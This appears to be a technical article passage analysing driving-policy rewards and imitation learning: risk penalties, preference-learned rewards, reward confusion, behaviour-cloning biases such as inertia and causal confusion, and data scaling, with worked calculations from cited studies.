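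If the cars are in line, this half of the penalty is based on [1 + (gap/D)⁴]⁻⁴, which is 0.06 at a gap of 7.4 metres, 0.47 at 5 metres and 0.79 at 3.7 metres. Time to collision would be infinite in all three cases. (The published formula also has a term for sideways distance. Taken literally, that term would make the penalty almost vanish when another car is directly ahead, so presumably the code sets it to zero once the cars overlap sideways.)

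Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA simulator and tested them at three unseen junctions without traffic lights. The table compares results without and with the risk penalty in their reward, as percentages of drives.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 |
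| 1.0 | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 42 per cent of the original rate, which the paper understates as a 21 per cent decrease. But nearly half of the gain disappears when one also counts the drives that left the road. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the route. The trade-off is hard to judge without knowing what was beside the road, because the simulation ends the drive as soon as the car leaves the road, while a real car could end up on a crowded pavement.

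The risk penalty also does not fix the final rewards. Leaving out the step-by-step terms, a successful trip earns 50 points and a full-speed crash loses 50, so one successful trip offsets one crash. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for being below the desired speed, so without discounting, 400 steps of waiting lose as many points as a full-speed crash. The blocked-road problem described earlier, which Abouelazm and colleagues set out to solve, therefore remains, although the risk penalty lowers the reward for approaching the obstacle.

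For vehicles on crossing paths, half of the risk penalty is based on time to collision, calculated as if both accelerated towards each other. This half starts at 7 seconds, far above the range in which researchers disagree about whether there is any danger, and reaches 0.54 of its maximum at 2 seconds. Much of what it penalises may therefore be ordinary traffic at a junction. A policy can reduce this penalty by yielding or by swerving away from other road users. Such swerving might be why more cars left the road, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

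An invalid near-miss measure is as open to reward hacking as any other faulty proxy. If the penalty depended only on ordinary time to collision, a policy could follow 5 metres behind another car without penalty, with both cars travelling at 108 km/h.

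## Learning a reward from labelled drives

A formula for near misses depends on its designer's guess about what danger looks like. A developer can instead collect labels, such as which of two drives people prefer or whether a drive ended in a crash, and fit a reward function to them. This removes the need to set weights by hand, but errors in the labels carry over into the reward.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

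The most common method starts with two recorded drives, A and B, and a person who picks the better one. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, gives each step a number, and adding these up gives the returns G(A) and G(B). The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(G(A) − G(B)))

If the two returns are equal, P is 50 per cent. If B's return is higher by 1, P is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, P is 95 per cent. When the person chose B, the loss is −ln P, which is small if P was high and large if P was low. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

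Suppose the return is w₁ times the kilometres covered plus w₂ times the number of cyclists the car passes too closely. Drive A covers 3 km with two close passes, and drive B covers 2 km with none. The rater picks B. If the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the returns are 3 and 2, so P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

The training algorithm changes each weight by a step size times (1 − P) times the difference between the two drives, which is −1 km for w₁ and −2 close passes for w₂. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ falls to 0.63 and w₂ to −0.73. The returns become 0.44 and 1.27, P rises to 0.70, and the loss falls to 0.36. The weight on distance fell too, although the rater probably doesn't object to long drives. One pair can't show whether the rater preferred the shorter distance or the fewer close passes, so the algorithm needs other pairs in which the longer drive doesn't also have more close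 passes.

The method is much better at learning that a crash is bad than at learning how bad it is. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer a successful trip to a parked car, and 99 per cent prefer the parked car to a crash. The model fits these choices with reward gaps of ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(99/1) = 4.60, so about three successful trips make up for one crash. For it to take 100,000 successful trips, the second gap would have to be about 139,000. But at a gap of 10 the model already predicts that 99.995 per cent of people will agree, and no survey could distinguish that from the agreement predicted at larger gaps. Asking people to compare gambles with small crash probabilities would help if they can do so reliably. Otherwise, the designer has to set the crash penalty separately.

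### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the recorded driving would have been a good choice, so it needs no comparisons. A common version assumes that people choose a drive τ with probability proportional to e^G(τ). Training then raises the reward for what the driver did and lowers it for other drives that the current reward favours.

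Recordings of good drivers contain hardly any crashes, so they don't show how large the crash penalty should be. Suppose the only alternative to normal driving is a crash, and the log contains a million drives without one. With a penalty of 50, the modelled probability of a crash is about e^(−50) per drive, which is practically zero even over a million drives. A penalty of a million fits the log equally well. Ordinary choices provide some evidence about the penalty, because someone who slows down near a school gives up time to reduce a risk. But to use that evidence, the developer must know how much slowing down reduced the risk.

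One remedy is to add examples of what not to do. *CREStE* (2025), a navigation system for mobile robots, lets an operator mark bad alternatives to a good path with the same start and goal, such as a path that veers off a pedestrian crossing. Training then lowers the reward along the bad paths. This teaches the robot which paths are worse, but still not how much harm they would do.

On public roads, nobody can record what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) obtains these missing outcomes by rerunning the same CARLA scene with a different action. *RISE* (2026) uses a video generator to continue real scenes into invented incidents. Simulated crashes have known causes but look artificial, while generated ones look more realistic but may not obey the laws of physics.

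### RELACS

*RELACS*, a research poster by Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, trains a reward model on simulated mistakes. Its CARLA dataset contains expert driving and *counterfactual* drives, in which the car follows a different instruction, such as "go left", or fails to brake. The model uses a short video clip to predict the penalty for infractions, the distance covered and the value of the car's situation. It can also identify the fault, such as a collision with a vehicle.

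The poster compares RELACS with Vista and VIPER, two rewards from video-prediction models that depend on how likely a clip is. Such a reward can give a high score to a predictable crash and a low score to safe driving in confusing traffic. The first four rows below are for real driving videos from YouTube, and the last is for simulated test clips.

| | Vista | VIPER | RELACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, expert driving | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
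| Mean score, near crash | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Mean score, crash | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with the label (ρ) | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with the true score in CARLA (ρ) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

RELACS learns from simulated videos and can distinguish a crash from expert driving in real ones, which Vista and VIPER barely do. This is the most encouraging result here, but the poster omits how many YouTube clips were tested and whether they include the impact. Including it would make the test much easier, because a wrecked car is easier to recognise than the driving that led to it.

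The scores also show the familiar problem with risk. A certain near crash scores 0.10 below expert driving and a crash scores 0.38 below, so under this reward a near crash is as bad as a 26 per cent chance of crashing. The poster tests RELACS on existing drives and reports no policy trained on its scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores would still track safety once a policy was optimised for them.

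*ReSim* (2025) uses a similar reward model, also trained on good and bad driving in CARLA, to score plans that no car has carried out. A video model predicts what the camera would see if the car followed the plan, and the reward model scores that video. If the video leaves out a collision that the plan would cause, the reward model cannot penalise the plan for it.

### Adding reward labels to real recordings

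Public datasets contain video, speed and acceleration but no rewards. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, add a reward to each frame so that a policy can learn from the recording without driving. They call the labels "human-aligned", but the reward is a hand-written formula with a switch. When the switch is off, the car earns points for speed. When it is on, the car loses points in proportion to

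v² / (d + ε)

where v is its speed, d is the distance to the pedestrian and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Contact adds a further penalty, and abrupt changes of speed always cost points.

To set the switch, software sorts the pixels of each image into classes such as road, vehicle and pedestrian, then adds up three risk factors: a pedestrian on the road, a zebra crossing hidden by traffic, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. The switch turns on when the total is high enough.

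Asodia and colleagues first tested the labels in CARLA, in scenes where a vehicle hid a crossing. In the hardest setting, the best of their three learning algorithms reached the goal in 91 per cent of 100 drives and hit a pedestrian or another road user in 3 per cent. With labels from a vision-language model, the figures were 77 and 6 per cent. A crude baseline that set the reward to zero in half of the training drives reached the goal in 89 per cent and had no collisions, so the new labels have no clear advantage in this setting. The algorithm also mattered a lot, since with another one the same labels produced a car that ran out of time in 58 per cent of drives.

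The test on real data used 1,315 frames of pedestrian crossings from an Audi dataset. One person marked each frame as safe or unsafe, and Asodia and colleagues compared these marks with the software's switch.

| | Software: unsafe | Software: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: unsafe | 92 | 226 |
| Annotator: safe | 235 | 762 |

The software flagged 29 per cent of the frames that the annotator called unsafe and 24 per cent of those the annotator called safe. The two agreed on 65 per cent of all frames, but they would have agreed on 63 per cent if each had flagged frames at random at the same overall rate. (The paper gives 341 as the number of frames the software flagged, but its breakdown adds up to 327.) The two sets of final rewards have similar distributions, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the same formula produced both.

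The annotator missed a pedestrian largely hidden by a road sign, and the software missed one in plain view, perhaps because of a painted road marking beneath the pedestrian. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it relied on one annotator and few frames. On these numbers, though, the labels do not yet justify the name "human-aligned".

### Learning from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

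The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of drives matches a person's, can also guide the choice of weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* on Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft), two simulated robots (Hopper and Reacher), and the racing game Gran Turismo 7. None of these tasks involves driving on public roads.

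In the Lunar Lander study, 11 specialists adjusted eight reward weights to match an expert's choices. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The six who saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average.

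Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective, *Soft-TAC*. For each pair, it is

y · tanh(α · (G(A) − G(B)))

where y is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B, and α sets how sharply it responds to differences in return. Training raises the average. The main difference from the logistic loss concerns pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the rejected drive is ahead by 3, the logistic loss still pushes the model to correct this with a strength of 0.95, while Soft-TAC with α = 1 pushes with a strength of 0.01. This limits the damage from wrong labels. It could also make the model ignore a correct but unusual label, such as that of the only rater who noticed a hidden pedestrian. The proof that Soft-TAC tolerates wrong labels requires that fewer than half of the labels for any pair are wrong.

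Soft-TAC's results were mixed. It was not significantly better than the logistic loss on Lunar Lander, Hopper or Reacher. On Hopper, policies trained with Soft-TAC earned an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

In Gran Turismo 7, researchers learned the reward weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 preferences, once for an aggressive style and once for a timid one. Preferences for aggressive racing reduced the collision penalty almost to zero, and the cars collided more than under the game's default reward. Preferences for timid racing raised the penalty from 0.5 to 2.4, and the cars collided less but finished further back. The method worked as intended in both cases, so its safety depends on whose preferences it learns from.

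### Rating candidate paths

Raters can also score single paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, software reduces these to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, including at least one good path. The raters can see how the other road users actually moved.

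A path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults. Under a literal reading of these rules, a path with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a safe path with unnecessary braking and inefficient driving.

The *rater feedback score* uses the three rated paths to grade a new one. At 11 metres per second or more, a path may differ from a rated path by 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and by 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five, and still receive that path's full rating. The limits are tighter at lower speeds. Beyond them, the score is

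rating × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. If the best path has a rating of 10 and a new path is 1.2 metres to one side of it after three seconds, the score at that point is 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. If the new path is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there and 8.2 on average. The calculation uses whichever rated path gives the highest score, and the result is never lower than 4.

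Across 19 entries in Waymo's public challenge, the rater score correlated only weakly with the average distance from the recorded path. One entry, WayNet, had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most. This is a good argument against grading by distance alone, because several different paths can be fine. But the rater score can also miss dangers. A path that passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist can still get full marks when the top-rated path leaves 1.5 metres. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) likewise warns that the score may fail to reflect critical hazards.

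Xu and colleagues also recommend the score as a training reward. Poutine, a model trained on it, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, trained to reduce the distance error, scored 7.56. But the two models also used different training data, and HMVLM, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 7.74. Poutine was also the only one of the three trained on the score used to grade them, so its lead doesn't show that it drives more safely.

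### How a learned reward becomes biased

A reward model can predict people's choices from a feature that is only correlated with what they care about. This is causal confusion in the reward rather than the policy, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in three simulated robot-arm tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each.

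| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to count distance in front of the mouth as positive and distance behind it as negative, so it gave the highest reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. That rule works for almost all the recorded pairs, so the test on unseen pairs could not reveal the error. A driving reward could go wrong in the same way if the safer drive in most pairs was also the slower one. It would predict the raters' choices well but also reward a car for joining a motorway very slowly.

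Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the situations in the training data, and performance got worse. A similar penalty worked well for Laidlaw and colleagues on the motorway merge. The two results are compatible, because Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed formula as their proxy and studied a different task. But a developer can't count on the penalty to make a learned reward safe.

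The reward model also needs access to everything that influenced the labels. When the feeding model could not observe the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A driving reward would have the same weakness if raters judged a video and the model received only the vehicles' positions.

Sometimes the rater can't see the hazard. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* used five raters, three of them researchers on the project. The other two had trouble telling from a path drawn on an image how the car would move, which made threats harder to anticipate. The researchers agreed on 79 per cent of the labels, but raters who share the same view can agree because they all missed the same pedestrian.

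When one score covers both comfort and safety, a rater who misses a hazard can score the dangerous path above the safe one. Suppose a car brakes hard for a child behind a van. A rater who sees the child might give the stop 10 points. A rater who doesn't might deduct one point for unnecessary braking and another for inefficiency, then give 10 to the path that continues towards the child. A reward fitted to the second rater's labels would discourage emergency braking, and adding raters who also miss the child would make the error more consistent.

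Recording raters' reasons would at least separate comfort from safety. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters state why they preferred a clip, and the reward model learns to predict the reasons along with the choice. Another option is to use the judgement of someone in the car. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats a recorded path as a bad example if a person took over within the next six seconds. That person could see the road directly, though a nervous driver would also mark some good paths as bad.

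Replacing the raters with a benchmark formula doesn't solve the problem. *DriveReward* (2026) argues that preferences alone are not enough to judge a driving path, because driving also has explicit measures. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one system, IRL-VLA, whose reward model is trained on an extended version of the PDM Score. Such a model takes less compute to run than the simulation behind the score, but it inherits the formula's tolerance for risk and adds errors of its own.

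### Checking a learned reward without the true one

Researchers usually check a learned reward by testing whether it predicts choices it was not trained on. A reward that fails this test is useless, but passing does not guarantee a good policy. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, some models that were right on 99.5 per cent of held-out pairs produced worse policies than models that were right on 98.5 per cent. Testing on new raters and new cities is harder and more informative than testing on a random sample of the same data.

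Developers can use crash labels to check a reward without relying on anyone's opinion. They set aside verified crashes before fitting the reward, pair each one with an uneventful drive on a similar road at a similar time of day, and cut both recordings just before impact. The reward should score the crash drive lower. Without the matching and the cut, a reward could pass by giving low scores to night driving or to the impact itself. Even if it ranks 100 independent pairs correctly, its error rate could still be up to 3 per cent under the 3/n rule. The crashes should include some that automated cars caused, because a policy may fail in ways that people don't.

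The sanity checks for hand-written rewards also work for learned ones. A developer can feed the model a crash, a parked car and a successful trip, then calculate how many successful trips offset the crash. This is easier when the reward is readable. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) uses people's comparisons of simulated driving videos to select and revise reward programs written by a language model. One of its example rewards deducts 100 points for a collision, but the last step limits the total to between −1 and 1, so a collision can lower the total by at most 2 points. Anyone who reads the code can discover this before training a car on it.

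Finally, the developer can train a policy on the reward and ask new judges to compare its drives with those of a trusted policy. If the new policy scores higher on the reward but the judges don't prefer it, the reward is probably wrong for the kinds of drives the new policy produces. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, for example, the learned reward gave 45 points to a robot arm that spun on the spot and 3 to one that reached for the target. A few videos would have shown which was better, and the judges' comparisons could then be used to repair the reward. Like other pairwise judgements, though, these comparisons would miss a small rise in the crash rate.

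## How training data put systematic errors into a driving policy

A policy trained only by imitation has no reward function to exploit. It can still make the same mistake repeatedly, because it copies whatever patterns the recorded driving contains, including some that have little to do with good driving.

### Too many frames of waiting

A car waiting at a red light is stationary for many frames but sets off only once. If a log contains 1,000 frames of a stationary car, and the driver's next action in 950 of them is to stay put, a policy that never sets off would match the driver in 95 per cent of these frames.

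The training objective does little to prevent this. If staying is coded as 0 and setting off as 1, a policy that ignores the traffic light minimizes its average absolute error by always predicting the median, which is 0. With squared error, the best single prediction is the mean, 0.05, which may be too little throttle to move the car. A policy that used the light could get all 1,000 frames right, but it would improve only the 50 in which the car sets off. A car that wrongly stays put faces the same situation in the next frame, so it makes the same mistake again.

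In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured what they call the *inertia problem* in the CARLA simulator. Their expert was a program with exact knowledge of the scene, and it produced 100 hours of usable driving in one town. The policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". It needs the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, but it can also learn the shortcut of not accelerating whenever the car is standing still.

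The researchers trained four policies on each of four amounts of driving data: 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. A drive counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the amount of data grew. The table compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours, as percentages of drives on routes without other traffic.

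| Test conditions | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97 → 96 | 1 → 2 |
| Training town, new weather | 99 → 99 | 1 → 1 |
| New town, familiar weather | 66 → 72 | 13 → 8 |
| New town, new weather | 91 → 55 | 4 → 42 |

Training on ten times as much data came with ten times as many timeouts when both the town and the weather were new, but more data helped when only the town was new. The figures are averages over three repetitions of the test, apparently with one policy trained on each amount of data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

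Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the extra hours of training data added more of the most common behaviour and too little variety. Their results for red lights fit this explanation. With 100 hours instead of 10, the share of lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47 to 27 per cent in the training conditions, but rose from 64 to 78 per cent when both the town and the weather were new.

The result also depends on how training starts. These policies began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without this pretraining, success rates were highest with 100 hours of data, but inertia failures again rose with more data. Pretrained policies with less data had even higher success rates. The experiment therefore shows that more data of this kind failed to fix the inertia problem, but not that more data makes a policy worse overall.

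Chance also affects which errors a policy learns. Training begins from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the *seed* fixes both. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their seed. In dense traffic, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no threat. Over twelve trainings, they reported a variation in the success rate of 38 per cent in dense traffic and 4 per cent in the empty town. The same data can apparently lead to opposite faults, so a developer who trains a policy once and finds that it stops too often can't tell how much of that comes from the data.

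To weaken the shortcut, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent without traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

Imbalance affected more than waiting, since the policy also reacted better to other vehicles if their model and colour were common in the training data. Real recordings are imbalanced too. In the internal NVIDIA data selected for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), lane keeping makes up 91.8 per cent, turns 5.2 per cent and lane changes 3 per cent. After training on 8,192 hours, the model's prediction error three seconds ahead was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Turns are probably harder to predict even with balanced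 data, but the overall average of 0.91 metres mostly reflects lane keeping.

### The brake light on the dashboard

The shortcut from zero speed to zero throttle is an example of causal confusion, since the expert stays still because of the red light, not the car's speed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy gets images of the road and the dashboard, another gets the same images with the dashboard covered, and both imitate the recordings well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for a pedestrian. The other doesn't, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

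Suppose each recorded stop lasts 30 frames and the light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets 29 of the 30 braking frames right. It misses only the frame in which the driver responded to the pedestrian.

Extra inputs can make driving worse because each one may add another misleading cue. The car's own recent movement is a common one. At ten frames per second, a driver's action rarely changes much between frames, so a policy can score well by inferring the previous action and repeating it. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in simple games and control tasks. They also reprint results from another group, which trained the same network with and without the car's past positions in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

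| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the recordings better but did worse on all three driving measures, although the collision figures vary a lot (standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6). Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the fault because the expert is driving in them, so the previous action is still a good guide to the next one.

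Naumann and colleagues left past movement out of their model because it can reveal too much about future movement. The model still received the car's speed and acceleration, which contain some of the same information. Without earlier frames, the model also had less information about how fast a cyclist was approaching.

Missing inputs can also mislead a policy. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a thesis on learning from recorded decisions, Shao (2025) explains that unrecorded factors can create false correlations in the data. For instance, if a driver pulls over after hearing a siren but the log has no sound, the policy may associate pulling over with whatever the camera recorded at the time.

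Experts that are programs often have this kind of hidden information. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts in CARLA react to road users that the learner's sensors can't detect. Suppose the expert passes 100 parked vans, five of which hide a pedestrian, and brakes only for those five. The vans all look alike to the learner, so not braking matches the expert 95 times out of 100. An expert that slowed down a little at every van would be a better teacher. The camera policy in *DriveZero* also learned from a policy that knew the exact positions of everything, so the camera policy could have picked up the same fault.

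### Drives that ended well

Most recorded drives end without a crash, and developers often make crashes even rarer in the training data. Codevilla and colleagues programmed their expert not to crash, then filtered out simulation failures and unusual cases. Logs like this contain almost no examples of the second before or after a collision. If no car in the recordings touches a cyclist, a policy can't learn from them that it should stop and stay where it is after touching one.

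Selection can also make a risky manoeuvre look safe. Suppose 1,000 drivers squeeze past a badly parked van and ten of them hit it. If the log leaves out the ten crashes, the policy imitates 990 smooth passes, with no evidence that the manoeuvre fails one time in a hundred.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for signs that policies notice danger too late. They trained policies on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset of mostly uneventful driving. They then fitted *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict where another car will be from a policy's internal activations. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the area close to the policy's own car became clearly stronger than usual only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

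A lack of crashes in the recordings can't be the whole explanation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, could have collisions during training and showed a similar pattern, although it crashed so rarely that the evidence is weak. The analysis also has a selection problem because it covers only drives that ended in a collision, which excludes any drive where a policy detected a dangerous car early and avoided it. The probes therefore show what happened inside the policies before crashes, but not how often the policies detected danger in time.

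A simulator's limits can also narrow the training data. Jeon and colleagues left out more than three quarters of the dataset because the simulator they used couldn't handle scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. A policy trained on the rest has no examples of stopping at a red light.

### The expert's habits

The expert in the inertia experiments drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns. It kept to the lane centre and never changed lanes or overtook, so a policy that imitated it perfectly would wait behind a parked van instead of going around it.

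Engineers programmed these habits into the expert, and the policy learned them from recordings of the expert's driving. Changing the expert's code would not change the policy until someone recorded new drives and retrained it. A car on the road may also contain hand-written rules. New training data won't correct a fault in those rules, although the fault may look exactly like a copied habit to an outside observer.

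A policy can also break a rule that its expert always obeyed. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), a policy committed 1.07 stop-sign offences per kilometre in CARLA, while its expert committed none. Someone who saw only the policy's driving might wrongly blame the expert for these offences.

A safe habit can become dangerous when a policy copies it with less information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CARLA experts know the exact speed and acceleration of other vehicles, which can lead to successful but dangerous demonstrations. Suppose a car 50 metres away is approaching at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 3.3 seconds. An expert that needs 3 seconds to turn across its path can go. If the car were approaching at 17.5 metres per second, a learner that estimated its speed as 15 would also go, but the car would arrive in 2.9 seconds,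 before the learner had finished turning.

Human drivers also break traffic rules. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit by 8 km/h, a policy that keeps to the limit has a larger imitation error than one that speeds as they do. Waymo's report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used only manual driving by the company's safety drivers to improve data quality. This probably removes some careless driving, but not the habits that safety drivers share.

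### Route hints

Many CARLA systems receive their route as *target points*, which are map positions in the lane centre, about 30 metres apart on average. Others receive only instructions such as "turn right". Jaeger and colleagues trained the same system with each kind of route information and tested it in two unseen towns.

| Route hint | Driving Score | Route completed | Departures from the route per km |
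|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Instructions, with shifted camera images in training | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target points | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

The Driving Scores are too close to tell apart, since they varied by up to 9 points between training runs. The difference in route completion is much clearer. To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lane. The planned path then led towards the nearest target point. The expert always drives through these points, so steering towards one usually brings the car back to the lane centre and corrects any error it has built up.

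The same shortcut is dangerous when the next target point lies beyond a bend. If the car and the point are each 20 metres from a right-angled corner, the straight line between them passes 14 metres inside the corner. In the tests, cars cut turns this way and drove into the opposing lane. The shortcut also depends on an accurate map. If a target point were half a metre left of the lane centre, the car would presumably drift left there every time.

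The system made this worse by averaging its image features over the whole scene, which discarded much of the information about where the road was. A design that kept this information cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding the shifted camera images, which show how to return to the lane, cut them to 0.10.

A second, useful bias concerns speed. The expert drove at 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but the policy planned speeds across the whole range. It output a single series of future positions, so when the same scene could lead to driving on or stopping, it often planned a speed in between. This made the car slow down when the situation was uncertain.

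Jaeger and colleagues tested this by having the policy assign probabilities to the expert's four speeds. If it assigns 70 per cent to 29 km/h and 30 per cent to stopping, the most likely speed is 29 km/h and the weighted average is about 20 km/h. Driving at the most likely speed caused 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.83 for the weighted average and 0.70 for the original output. Imitating the expert's speeds more closely made the driving worse because an error in copying them had been preventing crashes.

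With these changes, a longer training schedule and more data, the Driving Score rose from 39 to 70. The expert scored 94.

### Small errors that add up

When small errors carry a car away from the situations in the log, the harm depends on whether it can recover. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one frame out of 1,000 and drives for a minute at ten frames per second. If it always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.6 of its 600 frames in error. If it never recovers, the chance that it is in trouble by frame t is

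1 − 0.999ᵗ

Over the minute, this adds up to about 149 frames in error. In a two-minute drive, the average is 1.2 frames in error with recovery and about 502 without. An open-loop test gives 99.9 per cent accuracy in every case because errors never carry over to later frames.

According to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, the range of situations in the data limits behaviour cloning here. More hours of data don't necessarily widen that range. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance before the car left the drivable area improved with up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre, even though the error on recorded drives kept falling.

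Lane keeping was by far the most common manoeuvre in Naumann and colleagues' training data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the policy's lane-keeping errors. They partly blame the lack of recoveries from mistakes in that data. The simulator's artificial images may also have contributed, although altering the training images to narrow the gap between the two did not help.

A developer can deliberately add examples of recovery to the training data. Codevilla and colleagues sometimes pushed their expert's steering off course and recorded the expert's corrections, but not the pushes, for training. Their cars still got stuck at standstill, because learning to steer back into the lane doesn't teach a policy when to start moving.

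### What more data of the same kind changes

A larger dataset of the same kind of driving contains more turns and lane changes, so errors caused by too few examples should shrink. In NVIDIA's data, the error for every manoeuvre fell as the dataset grew, but more and more slowly. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours lowered the overall error by less than 3 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that lowering it by a further 5 per cent would take about 273,000 more hours, and they say their estimates tend to be optimistic. Some of the remaining error may not be a fault, because a driver can often do more than one reasonable thing.

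More data can weaken a false cue if it contains cases in which the cue is absent or misleading. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other cars from their test scenes, their policies left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. This suggests that the policies had used other cars as a cue for where to drive. The effect was smaller with more training data, perhaps because the larger sets included more scenes with few cars. More data does not make the brake light a less reliable cue, however, because the light comes on every time the driver brakes.

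A larger log doesn't change the proportions either. If the log grows tenfold, 9,500 of 10,000 stationary frames show the driver staying put, and a policy that always stays put is still 95 per cent accurate on them. The policy has more chances to learn what the other 500 frames have in common, but the inertia experiments show that it may not. Variety matters as well as quantity. Jaeger and colleagues tripled their data by repeating the same routes with different traffic, and the Driving Score rose from 54 to 60, though scores with the larger dataset varied by 6 points between training runs.

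The evidence on compounding errors conflicts. Jeon and colleagues at NVIDIA found that driving in simulation improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, who had 447,000 hours, found that simulated failures kept falling as they increased training compute by scaling up model size and data together. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Waymo's models received a map and the positions of road users, while NVIDIA's had to work from camera images. Waymo's simulated drives also lasted only 30 seconds, or about 170 metres at the average speed in its training data, which left less room for errors to build up than NVIDIA's one-kilometre drives.

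Waymo's result is little evidence about inertia, because Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted how strongly each policy preferred to make progress. They did this to keep the balance between driving too far and not far enough similar across models, which could have hidden a general tendency to make too little progress.

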